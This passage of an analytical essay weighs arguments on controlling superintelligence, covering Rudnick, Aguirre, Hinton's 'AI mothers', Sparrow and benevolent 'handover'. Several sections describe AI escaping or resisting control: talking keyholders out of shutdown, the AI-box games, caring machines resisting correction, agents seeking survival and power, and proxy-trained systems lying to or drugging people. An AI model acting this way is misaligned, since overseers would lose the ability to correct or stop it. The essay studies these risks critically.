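As the car departs further from the literal order, the passenger is less likely to die from a foolish command, but the car decides more for him. Yampolskiy adds that people are also a danger to themselves and others, and may give contradictory or malicious orders. These dangers remain if people keep control, but handing control to AI makes them "subject to AI's whims". He doesn't think merging people with machines would solve the problem, because the human brain would be the slow part of the combination and would eventually stop being part of it.

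But a car that pulls onto the shoulder has done what the passenger asked without endangering him. Most people would call that both safe and under control. Yampolskiy can count it as a failure only because he requires complete safety. He holds that safety cannot be partial when humanity's survival is at stake, and that the most people can hope for is "safer AI". Nuclear weapons have never been completely safe either, and governments have had to decide how much risk to accept and how to reduce it.

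His argument is more convincing when the order is one that nobody could carry out literally. If a finance minister tells a superintelligent system to end a recession, she doesn't know which steps would work, so the system has to choose nearly all of them and may also have to decide what counts as the end of the recession. She gave the order, but she is more like the passenger on his way to the gym than the one on the shoulder. More capable systems will probably get more orders of this kind, because people will ask them for things they don't know how to do themselves.

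### An argument from the definition

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, a paper on PhilArchive, argues that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence. If he is right, the conclusion follows from the meanings of the words, and no advance in engineering could change it.

He assumes that humans have solved the control problem and derives a contradiction. If they have, then at least one person can limit what a superintelligence does. Anyone who can do that must be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, so at least one person is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, so the assumption must be false.

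The weakest premise is that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick describes a less intelligent organism controlling a more intelligent one. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree, apparently by acting on the ant's muscles rather than its brain. The fungus then grows out of the ant's body and infects other ants. Rudnick therefore restricts his premise to superintelligences, but he then has to explain why they should be different.

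Nobody can beat AlphaZero at chess in a fair game, and he thinks controlling a superintelligence would be a similar contest in which the only rules were the laws of physics. He also cites two experiments in which Yudkowsky played the role of an AI confined to a box, able to communicate with a human gatekeeper only by text. The gatekeepers stood to gain $10 if they kept him in, but both let him out.

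These are reasons to expect control to fail in practice, but they don't show that successful control is logically impossible. The chess comparison also leaves out the fact that someone sets up the board. Even a weak player should beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero starts with only its king, and no law of physics forbids that setup. Engineers who build a superintelligence also choose its starting position. They could run it on a sealed computer with no outputs and a battery that lasted an hour, which would limit it for its whole existence. It might find a way out in the actual world, but Rudnick's argument requires that it get out in every possible world.

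Rudnick considers the objection that builders could give a system a goal while it was only as intelligent as a person, and that it would keep this goal as it improved itself. He also considers whether a superintelligence might consent to human limits. He replies that people would not have significant control in either case, because such control requires a limit that exists only because of human action and lasts as long as the system does. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in the system's memory and change its goals, or the system might withdraw its consent.

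This reply shows only that the limit might not last. If it does last in some possible world, people there have significant control by Rudnick's own definition, even if they could never be certain of it. A cosmic ray could also strike if the controller were far more intelligent than the system, so this danger gives no reason to think control depends on intelligence.

### Control inversion

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues, without relying on a proof of this kind, that meaningful human control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable. Under his definition, people have meaningful control only if they can understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. One of his reasons is that control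 is adversarial and would set people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are.

Aguirre doesn't think a well-meaning system would solve the problem. In his newsletter *Import AI 435*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) recounts Aguirre's analogy of a chief executive who runs at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. If she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. Her staff are loyal, but they can't wait ten weeks for a decision, so they find ways to settle things without her. She keeps her title and her right to overrule them, but by the time she has read about one decision, they have made many more that depend on it.

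Aguirre concludes that AI will increasingly absorb power instead of giving it to people as a tool does. A crane gives its operator power because it lifts only what she chooses, but an autonomous system makes its own choices, and people lose more by interrupting it as it becomes more capable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought that expects the first state to build superintelligence to gain overwhelming military and economic superiority. The paper points out that this view assumes the state's operators could keep the system under control. If Aguirre is right, that state would lose its power to the system along with everyone else.

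The example of the slow executive is a better argument than the proofs because it explains how people could lose control without anyone disobeying them. But she loses control partly because she tries to manage the company day to day. Many company boards meet only a few times a year, yet they can set strategy, forbid a whole line of business and dismiss the management. People could govern a superintelligence similarly, through a few general decisions. They would need reliable reports of what it had done. Boards get such reports from auditors who work at the same speed as the managers. The auditors of a superintelligence would probably have to be AI systems too, and people would have to know that they could trust those systems.

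The executive could also order her company to wait for her, but it would get less done, and rivals that didn't wait would overtake it. She therefore loses control partly because of competition, and she could keep control if every company agreed to wait.

### The case for not building it

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for people to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence and the superintelligence that would follow it, and build other kinds of AI instead. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current methods and understanding. It thinks such a system would very probably pursue goals, and that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones. It also thinks governments could still prevent the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive policy response. The philosopher Robert Sparrow opposes building superintelligence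 because he thinks even a friendly one would be humanity's master.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the development "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Prince Harry, Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

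Neither MIRI nor the Statement claims that control is impossible in principle. MIRI's forecast is about present methods, and Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has said that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure. The Statement's ban would make no sense as a temporary measure if the conditions for lifting it could never be met. So the case for not building superintelligence doesn't depend on the arguments of Alfonseca and colleagues or Rudnick, and the weaknesses in those arguments don't undermine it. It requires only that control would have a substantial chance of failing if people tried it soon, and that they would not get a second chance if it failed.

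This position is close to Altman and Brockman's proposal, which also puts human control ahead of building superintelligence. The two differ mainly over who decides, since Altman and Brockman would require a laboratory to show that its safeguards were sufficient, while the Statement requires the agreement of scientists in general and of the public.

One reply is that people would have an advantage over a superintelligence because they would be the ones building it. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) grants that chimpanzees should be careful about building humans, but argues that humans would control many aspects of how they build new agents and how much power they give them. Yampolskiy quotes a writer named Baumann, who puts the chance of successful alignment at about 80%, partly because people need to find only one approach that works. But they would have to recognise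 that approach before relying on it, and a 20% chance of failure would still be a strong reason to wait.

Enforcing a ban is a harder problem. A state that expects the first superintelligence to bring overwhelming superiority has reason to cheat and to suspect its rivals of cheating. One builder's success could defeat the ban everywhere. Supporters can point out that training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but this will help less as better algorithms reduce the computing power required. A ban must also define what it forbids. Russell points out that systems can be far ahead of people in some fields and behind in others, which suggests that any definition will be partly arbitrary.

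The Future of Life Institute says that AI tools could help to solve humanity's most pressing problems without superintelligence. If it is wrong about some of them, such as diseases that only a superintelligence could cure, a decades-long ban on superintelligence would lead to many deaths.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that both sides pay too much attention to whether a superintelligence would escape control. In his view, the fundamental danger is the power it would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies much more easily. A system that obeyed every order could help a terrorist design a plague. He argues that many people have wrongly dismissed the risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. He also argues that much work on alignment, though well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. On his account, there would be a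 strong reason not to build superintelligence even if people could reliably command it.

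## The view that AI should care for humans rather than obey them

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence. But according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he thinks more powerful AI is inevitable because people already find it so useful. Like Aguirre, he doubts that anyone could command such a machine, so he proposes building machines that want to look after people.

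### From assistants to mothers

Hinton made the proposal in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan) reports that he criticised technology companies for trying to keep humans "dominant" over "submissive" AI. He said this would fail because much smarter machines would find ways around any restriction, and might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) also reports his disputed prediction that any smart AI agent will soon try to stay alive and gain more control. Hinton knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controlled a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, though he admitted he didn't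 know how.

Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* quotes Hinton as saying that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. This would give up the power that Nadella most wants people to keep, but Hinton thinks they would lose it anyway. In the interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he dismissed kill switches, arguing that a machine better than people at persuasion would talk whoever held the switch out of using it. If he is right, people would be safer with a machine that cares for them than with one they count on being able to shut off.

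Hinton gave his fullest account of the idea in the same interview. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she genuinely cares about it. An AI with similar instincts could rewrite its own code to remove them, but Hinton thinks it would not want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal feelings because the baby would suffer. He also thinks that if one AI mother turned against people, the others would restrain it. He called the wish to stay in charge "a sort of classic male view of the world". He added that countries competing to build the smartest AI could still share methods for making it not want to take over, because they could do so without revealing how their best systems work.

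In a talk in Toronto in April 2026, Hinton said that AI should care more about people than about itself. According to one of his slides, it should want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

Hinton's public statements in November 2026 were bleaker. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reports him saying that people might turn out to have been better off without AI. A week later, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that being intelligent is very different from wanting what people want. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he compared human supervision of a more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He also said there are "not many examples in nature" of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, which is a weaker claim than saying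 there is only one example.

He still supports outside restraints too. In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

### What makes a mother care

In mammals, the hormones of pregnancy prepare the mother's brain to care for an infant. Birth and suckling then release oxytocin, which makes her milk flow and helps her to bond with the baby. Care can also develop without pregnancy. In the 1960s the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt found that after about a week of constant exposure to pups, female rats that had never been pregnant, and even males, would gather the pups into a nest and crouch over them. Human fathers and adoptive parents also come to care deeply about children they did not bear.

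But exposure has this effect only on a brain that natural selection has shaped for it. Over millions of generations, infants whose parents neglected them tended to die, so their parents' indifference was less likely to be passed on. Hinton is right that maternal care took a huge amount of evolution to produce. Developers would need to produce comparable care in AI without all those failures, at least once a failure could be catastrophic.

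Natural selection did not make mothers unconditionally devoted. The biologist Robert Trivers explained why in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). Suppose that another month of breastfeeding adds B to an infant's prospects of surviving and reproducing, and takes C from those of a future brother or sister. The mother is equally related to both children, so selection favours mothers who stop once C reaches B. The infant shares on average only half its genes with a full sibling, so selection favours infants that keep demanding milk until C reaches twice B. If B is 3 and C is 4, selection favours a mother who stops and an infant who protests. Trivers used this reasoning to explain why weaning so often involves a struggle.

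Maternal care also depends on circumstances. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected evidence that human mothers with too little food or help have often neglected or abandoned newborns.

An AI has no genes to pass on, so it need not have this conflict with the people it cares for, and engineers could try to make it more devoted than any animal. But an AI that cared for all of humanity would still have to divide its care among them. Hinton told Zhao that aligning AI with human values is like drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles to each other, because people's values conflict. His own proposal has the same problem. If half a country wants a dam and the other half wants to save the valley it would flood, an AI mother can't satisfy everyone, however much it cares about them.

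### What a baby's cry can do

A baby's cry is very effective within narrow limits. It can wake a mother from deep sleep, and in some nursing mothers the sound alone starts the milk flowing. But she learns little from it except that something is wrong, and has to work out whether the baby is hungry, cold or in pain. She can also go against the baby's wishes, as when it screams at a vaccination and gets the vaccination anyway. Crying can even bring harm instead of care, since it is a common trigger for the shaking that injures or kills some infants.

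A baby has a little control over feeding, because it can start a feed by crying and end it by turning away, but it has none over where the family lives or whether its mother goes back to work. It influences its mother without controlling her, and it does well mainly because of what she wants. Hinton's example therefore shows how a less intelligent party could be safe without controlling a more intelligent one, rather than how it could gain control. That may be enough for his argument.

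A cuckoo chick comes closer to controlling the birds that feed it. It hatches in the nest of a smaller species, such as the reed warbler, pushes out the other eggs and grows to several times its hosts' weight. Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble showed in 1998 that a single chick gets the warblers to bring as much food as they would for a whole brood by making a rapid call that sounds like many hungry warbler chicks. When the researchers replaced the cuckoo with a single blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers brought less food, but when the researchers also played cuckoo calls beside the nest, the warblers brought as much as they had for the cuckoo.

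The cuckoo chick shows that a helpless animal can steer the one it depends on, even when this does the host great harm. It is not quite the case Hinton was looking for, because a warbler is not obviously more intelligent than a cuckoo. The chick's power is also limited, because it can get only food and hosts can evolve defences. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia, for example, abandon about 40% of the nests in which a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo has hatched.

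The cuckoo also illustrates a danger in Hinton's plan. Warblers respond to a sound that usually comes from their own young, even when something else makes it. Similarly, developers who trained an AI on signs that people were content might produce a machine that cared about the signs rather than about whether people were content. It could then produce those signs in the easiest way, perhaps by drugging people or telling them pleasant lies. Hinton sees this problem in current training methods. According to Field, he said in November that a system that gives answers people like may not be pursuing the goals they intended.

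### Whether a machine could care

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have, Boran (2026) reports in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*. Boran adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which wouldn't guarantee how it would behave when its incentives change.

One reply is that a machine might provide the benefits of care without feeling anything, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. For safety, the machine needs to act reliably for people's good, even when it could gain by doing otherwise.

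Hinton would go further, because he thinks AI systems are already conscious. In the interview with Zhao, he imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot points to one side of an object that is straight ahead. When it learns about the prism, it says it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side. Hinton argues that it would be using "subjective experience" exactly as people do. Even if he is right, this is weak support for the idea that AI can care about people, because a chatbot can notice that its view was distorted without minding whether anyone gets hurt.

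Thagard's objection is more serious if it is about reliability. Several things keep a mother caring for her baby, including hormones, her distress when it cries and other people's disapproval, so she usually continues when one of them fails. A trained system might have only a single learned tendency to be kind, with nothing to back it up if that tendency fails in a situation unlike those in training.

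Hinton answers that a caring machine would resist losing its care. This is reasonable, since a father who loved his children would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them. But the same reasoning applies to almost any aim, including a slightly wrong one. A machine that valued people's safety far above their freedom would resist correction in order to protect them. So if care would last as Hinton expects, developers would have to get it right before the machine became powerful enough to resist them. He also said only that "most" AI mothers would keep their instincts, and he relies on them to restrain the rest. That would work only if the caring systems were together at least as powerful as the others.

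Boran also calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily by intention, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Like Dupré, in *Mommy Issues*, she questions whether maternal instinct exists. The biology suggests that hormones do play a part in care, but that they don't make it automatic in every mother or restrict it to women. The charge of sexism is a fair criticism of Hinton's wording, but the proposal doesn't depend on the carer being female.

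The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* describes a wider range of carers. Grandparents, older siblings and unrelated adults have always helped raise children. Teachers and therapists help people form their own goals, and have to balance guidance against autonomy. A good teacher is a better model for AI than a mother with a newborn, because students can argue with their teachers, as the best students do, according to the column.

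Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and a friend of Hinton's, called the proposal "the wrong way to frame it" in another session at Ai4. According to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*, she wants AI to preserve human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity or choose to do so. Robert Sparrow has the most developed explanation of why people would lose their dignity even if they were looked after well.

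### Why a kind master is still a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that people might never regain control once computers had it, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even the lucky outcome would be a disaster, because people would be slaves. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory, according to which one agent dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold:

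1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference affects at least some of the choices open to the other.

A dog owner meets all three conditions even if he lets the dog run all over the house, because he can shut the door whenever he likes.

A supporter of Hinton might object to the second condition. On Pettit's account, interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can choose it at will, without having to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. An AI mother would interfere only for people's good, so perhaps her power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. In Pettit's view, interference is compatible with freedom when people can effectively contest it if it does not answer to their interests or ideas. Sparrow says that power must be "hostage to reason". The ruler must justify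 its decisions in terms that people accept, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, in the case of a government by overthrowing it as a last resort.

Suppose an AI forbids a city to build a bridge because it predicts an earthquake. It publishes its reasons and patiently answers every objection, but most residents remain unconvinced. They have had a fair hearing, but they have no power over the decision, because the bridge will be built only if the AI chooses to allow it.

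Sparrow considers a version in which the AI acts as an executive, asking people what they want and then bringing it about. He sees some merit in this, since AI can help people achieve their own goals. But writers on friendly AI generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power, which is why they think it so important to make it friendly. On that assumption, the executive would serve people only as long as it wanted to.

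Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Citizens of a republic can do this even if some are much richer than others. People living under a superintelligence would have reason to pander to it, as dogs work to please the people who feed them, and would find it harder to plan while worrying about how it might react. But the test relies on people being able to tell whether others dominate them, and someone who had grown up with a perfectly reliable AI might fear it no more than airline passengers fear the pilot. Sparrow would still say that the AI dominated her, so most of his argument rests on the AI's power rather than on how people would feel.

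### An AI that could never want to harm anyone

The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that is certain never to act against people, because it begins with a desire to serve them and never wants to change its own motives. This is essentially the AI mother that Hinton proposes. Sparrow admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he answers that the machine could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would remain subject to its whims. On the republican view, domination depends on what rulers can do, whatever their motives.

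He then says that preserving human freedom would require an AI that could not act against human interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that a machine with such limits would count as an agent, or that people could impose them on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also make it more dangerous if its idea of human interests was wrong.

This answer concedes more to Hinton than Sparrow seems to intend. If a firm enough limit on what the machine could want would make people free, then the objection is no longer to the machine's power itself. Hinton and Sparrow would differ mainly over how firmly anyone can fix a machine's motives, which is largely an engineering question. But Sparrow could still argue that people must be able to contest the machine's decisions. Even a machine that loved people and was unable to want to harm them could misjudge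 what was good for them, like the AI that forbids the bridge, and they would have no way to overrule it.

Some philosophers reject the republican premise that depending on another's goodwill makes a person unfree. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody could be free by this standard. The people of any village could join together to burn down one neighbour's house. A law against arson doesn't remove this power, since it works only if enough people are willing to uphold it. The neighbour is safe because the others don't want to harm him, and most people would call him free.

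Pettit answers that a group of people who could combine but have not is not yet an agent, and so does not dominate anyone. Whether or not this rescues his theory, it does not apply to a superintelligence, which would be a single agent from the start. Human rulers also need other people's cooperation. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave needs soldiers and officials to keep him in office, and they may not cooperate. A superintelligence that ran its own power stations and robots might not need anyone's help.

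Niko Kolodny, another critic of the republican account, argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that what people object to in such cases is being set beneath another person in a hierarchy. Applied to AI, this suggests that it matters whether the machine is conscious. People are subject to the weather without being its inferiors, and if a superintelligence were just a complex mechanism, depending on it might be no more degrading. If it were a conscious being that loved people and made their decisions for them, it would be much easier to see them as its inferiors. Hinton's belief that AI is conscious therefore makes his proposal more vulnerable to this objection.

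### Children grow up

Children are a better test of the republican premise than pets, because almost everyone accepts that parents should have power over them. A parent can forbid a four-year-old to leave the house, and the child has no effective way to contest it. Yet few people think this wrongs the child, partly because small children can't yet judge what is dangerous and partly because their subjection ends. John Locke compared it to swaddling clothes, which support an infant until it outgrows them. Good parents try to raise children who no longer need them, and in the meantime courts and social workers can intervene if parents are cruel.

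Hinton's proposal has none of these features except, possibly, the first. The gap between people and a superintelligence would probably never close, and his slide about people's "rather limited potential" suggests that he doesn't expect it to. No one would have authority over the AI mothers except other AI mothers. Being less intelligent than a machine also probably doesn't make an adult like a child. A person who plays chess much worse than a computer is still competent to decide whom to marry and where to live.

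Some people do need lifelong care, and Hinton mentions mothers who still want their disabled children to do as well as they can. Such cases show that permanent dependence can be acceptable. But guardians usually answer to a court, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) has encouraged states to help disabled adults make their own decisions rather than decide for them. A caring AI could do the same by explaining the earthquake risk as clearly as possible and then letting the city choose. That would be much better than keeping people as pets, though they would still depend on the AI to keep letting them choose.

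### Accepting benevolent rule

Some AI builders already accept that machines may rule benevolently. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a major AI laboratory who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said he would have preferred another outcome but saw no alternative once people achieved superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". He thought AI rule was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regarded ceding control to a benevolent AI, which they call "handover", as one of the better outcomes.

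Teslo's evidence comes from conversations, so it doesn't show how common the view is. The view contrasts with Altman and Brockman's insistence later that month on keeping control.

Teslo quotes one of the more enthusiastic supporters, the writer Scott Alexander, who would be willing to ask a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that they could ever establish this, and asks what would happen to democracy and at what point most of humanity would have consented.

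Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, presumably including when the alternative is extinction. But people have to choose between extinction and handing over control only if they can't stop building superintelligence, and Teslo heard that claim from a man who was helping to build it.

Supporters of handover also need to explain why it should be permanent. If the AI governed as well as they hope, people would rarely want to take power back, so letting them keep that right would do little harm. It would do great harm only if people were likely to use it badly, for example by electing a demagogue who shut the AI down and started a war. That risk is a serious argument for a permanent handover, but dictators have long made the same argument against elections, and permanence would make it hard to correct a mistake about the AI.

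### How an AI treats weaker agents

Before relying on an AI's care, people would want evidence of it. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose looking at how a system treats agents less capable than itself. They call this the Shepherd Test, after a shepherd who protects a flock but sometimes kills some of the animals. They report no experiments.

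In one proposed scenario, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often malfunctions and a simulated pet that needs charging. Developers reward the household robot only for the overall state of the home and give it no rules about the others. It might free the cleaning robot when it gets stuck, or keep the pet away from the charger to save electricity. Observers would also ask it to justify its actions.

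Despite the test's name, passing it is not a sign of kindness. Bouneffouf and colleagues score a system from 0 to 1 on how far it uses weaker agents for its own goals, how far it controls them, how much priority it gives to preserving itself, and how much it cares for them without benefiting. To pass, it needs high scores on the first three but only a moderate score on care. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for each of the first three and 0.4 for care. A factory farmer who scored 0.9 on the first three and 0.5 on care would pass, while a devoted mother who scored 0.95 on care but 0.1 on using her child would fail.

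This is because the test is meant to detect when an AI has begun to relate to weaker beings as humans relate to animals, which Bouneffouf and colleagues consider a potentially dangerous threshold. They also write that a system that passed would recognise the ethical risks of domesticating humans and avoid them, but the scoring does not ensure this. Ethical justification is one of the four components in their verbal description, but it has no separate score in the formula.

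The idea could still be useful to supporters of the care view if they rewarded systems for scoring high on care and low on exploitation. They would need to test how a system treats a weaker agent when it would gain from neglecting that agent and has no reason to think anyone is watching. They would also need better subjects than a toy robot. A system that leaves a broken toy on the floor harms nobody and might still be kind to people, while one that always picks it up might only have learned to keep the house tidy.

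## The view that dominance is a primate habit wrongly applied to machines

Supporters of command and supporters of care both assume that either people or machines will be in charge, though they disagree about which should be. Some scientists think this assumption is mistaken. They argue that people expect a clever machine to compete for rank because people are apes whose ancestors did. Hinton came close to this view when he called the wish to stay in charge a male way of seeing the world, but he still expects AI to be more powerful than people, while these scientists doubt that there is any contest. Whether the scientists are right depends partly on what animals gain from having ranks.

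### What a pecking order does

The study of dominance began with a Norwegian boy, Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who at ten started recording which hens pecked which. He found that some hens could peck all the others at feeding time, while others took pecks from everyone, according to *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022). He published the result in 1922 as a *Hackliste*, or pecking order. A hen's rank did not simply reflect her strength. Two hens seemed to settle which ranked higher when they first met, and the ranking held unless some rare incident reversed it, according to *Universality out of order* (Holme, 2022).

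Biologists now define dominance by this habit of giving way. Under the definition Carlos Drews proposed in 1993, one animal dominates another if it consistently wins their repeated conflicts because the other yields instead of escalating. Dominance is therefore a relationship between two animals, and a hierarchy is the pattern these relationships form across a group. Hierarchies are usually orderly, so if A dominates B and B dominates C, A probably dominates C.

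In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich use the Hawk-Dove game, a model from evolutionary biology, to explain why animals evolve to give way. Suppose that two equally strong animals find food worth 4 points, and that losing a fight costs 10. If both fight, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which averages −3. If only one is willing to fight, it gets all 4 and the other gets nothing. If neither is willing, they share the food and get 2 each. When the animals have no cue for which of them should yield, natural selection favours each being willing to fight 40% of the time, and they average only 1.2 points per meeting.

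If the animals let some difference between them decide which one yields, such as which arrived first, the fighting stops and the average rises to 2. The animal that yields gets nothing, but it would average −3 if it fought, so it does better to yield, even if it has to do so every time. A low-ranking hen may therefore do badly under the pecking order and still have no reason to defy it.

This reasoning isn't specific to primates, or even to clever animals. Strauss and colleagues report that nearly all animal societies have some kind of dominance hierarchy. Paper wasps signal status with their facial markings, and spotted hyenas inherit rank from their mothers. Calling dominance a "primate habit" is therefore too narrow, although people presumably got their version of it from ape ancestors.

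### Rank among people

Even before they can talk, people seem to expect contests for rank. Thomsen and colleagues (2011), in *Big and Mighty*, showed 16 infants aged 11 to 16 months an animation of two blocks, one large and one small, each with an eye and a mouth. The blocks first crossed a stage separately, in opposite directions, then met in the middle, where one bowed down and moved aside to let the other past. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. These infants looked for an average of 20 seconds when the large block gave way and 12 seconds when the small one did.

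A second experiment found the same difference in ten-month-olds but not in eight-month-olds. To test whether infants simply found a big falling block more interesting to watch, Thomsen and colleagues also had each block make the same movements with nobody in its way. The gap in looking time almost disappeared, at 6.9 seconds against 6.3. The five experiments included 144 infants in all.

Infants also take allies into account. In *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships*, a later study of 9- to 12-month-olds, two characters of the same size came from rival groups. The infants expected one of them to win only if its own group had seen the conflict.

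The blocks didn't look like animals, but giving them faces and conflicting goals was enough for the infants to expect the larger one to prevail. This supports the idea that people will see their dealings with a machine as a contest for rank, particularly if the machine talks. The support is only indirect, because infants' looking times can't show where an adult's fear of AI comes from.

People can also gain rank without frightening anyone. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Henrich and Gil-White argued that humans evolved to defer freely to skilled people in exchange for the chance to learn from them. A young hunter might flatter the best tracker in the camp so that he can go along and watch. Prestige in this sense rests on admiration, unlike dominance, which rests on fear. In *Two ways to the top* (2013), Cheng, Tracy and colleagues tested whether both could bring influence in the same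 group. They had strangers carry out a task together and then asked them how much they feared and admired each of the others. The people who were feared and the people who were admired had both gained influence.

Prestige probably matters more than dominance for relations with AI, because it can concentrate influence without threats. Morgan, Watson and colleagues put 800 people into 80 groups and asked them whether sets of dots contained more blue or more yellow (*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, 2026). In 40 of the 50 rounds, each person also chose a group member to copy. They could see how often people had copied each member and how accurate that member had recently been.

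No participant could force another to do anything, yet influence became very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if people copied everyone equally and close to 1 if they all copied one person, averaged 0.47. Participants weighted past copying more than three times as heavily as accuracy when they could see each member's accuracy on only one round, but less than half as heavily as accuracy when they could see ten rounds.

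An AI system could gain influence in the same way without wanting it. If it were useful, people would copy one another in relying on it, especially where they found its answers hard to check. Prestige does not always go to those who know most. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found that neither prestige nor dominance was related to knowledge of the task.

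### Farmers, wheat and elephants

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes the fullest case against thinking about AI in terms of dominance in *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He thinks the idea of a dominance hierarchy makes little sense beyond a single species, and that such hierarchies may be no more than "a hack to help half-clever monkeys of the same species get along".

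Agüera y Arcas asks whether farmers dominate wheat, as most people would say, or wheat dominates farmers. The anthropologist James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* that agriculture greatly damaged the health and freedom of the people who took it up. They had to clear land for wheat, water it and weed around it, and once their numbers had grown they could not go back to foraging. Agüera y Arcas concludes that it is hard to say who is the boss, and that the question wrongly treats wheat as if it were a person.

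He thinks AI systems are not "fellow apes vying for status". They have no reason to snatch people's food or steal their partners, and they depend on people, wheat and cows even more than people do.

The wheat example is less puzzling if one separates control over a system from being in control of one's own life. A farmer has a great deal of control over her wheat, since she can plough it under tomorrow. But farmers as a whole were not in control of their lives if they could no longer choose to stop farming. People could come to depend on AI in the same way without any AI outranking them. Even without a dominant AI, O'Shei's programmer would still have to use AI tools or lose her job.

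Agüera y Arcas concedes that AI differs from wheat in an important way, because it can model every kind of human behaviour, including the unpleasant kinds. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Agüera y Arcas thinks the ability to model jealousy and possessiveness is useful, because AI has to understand people, but says that with few exceptions nobody would want AI to behave like that.

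This concession weakens his argument more than he admits. Apes got their interest in rank from natural selection, but language models learn from what people write, and people have written about rivalry and conquest for thousands of years. A system could therefore pick up domineering behaviour without an evolutionary history of competing for mates.

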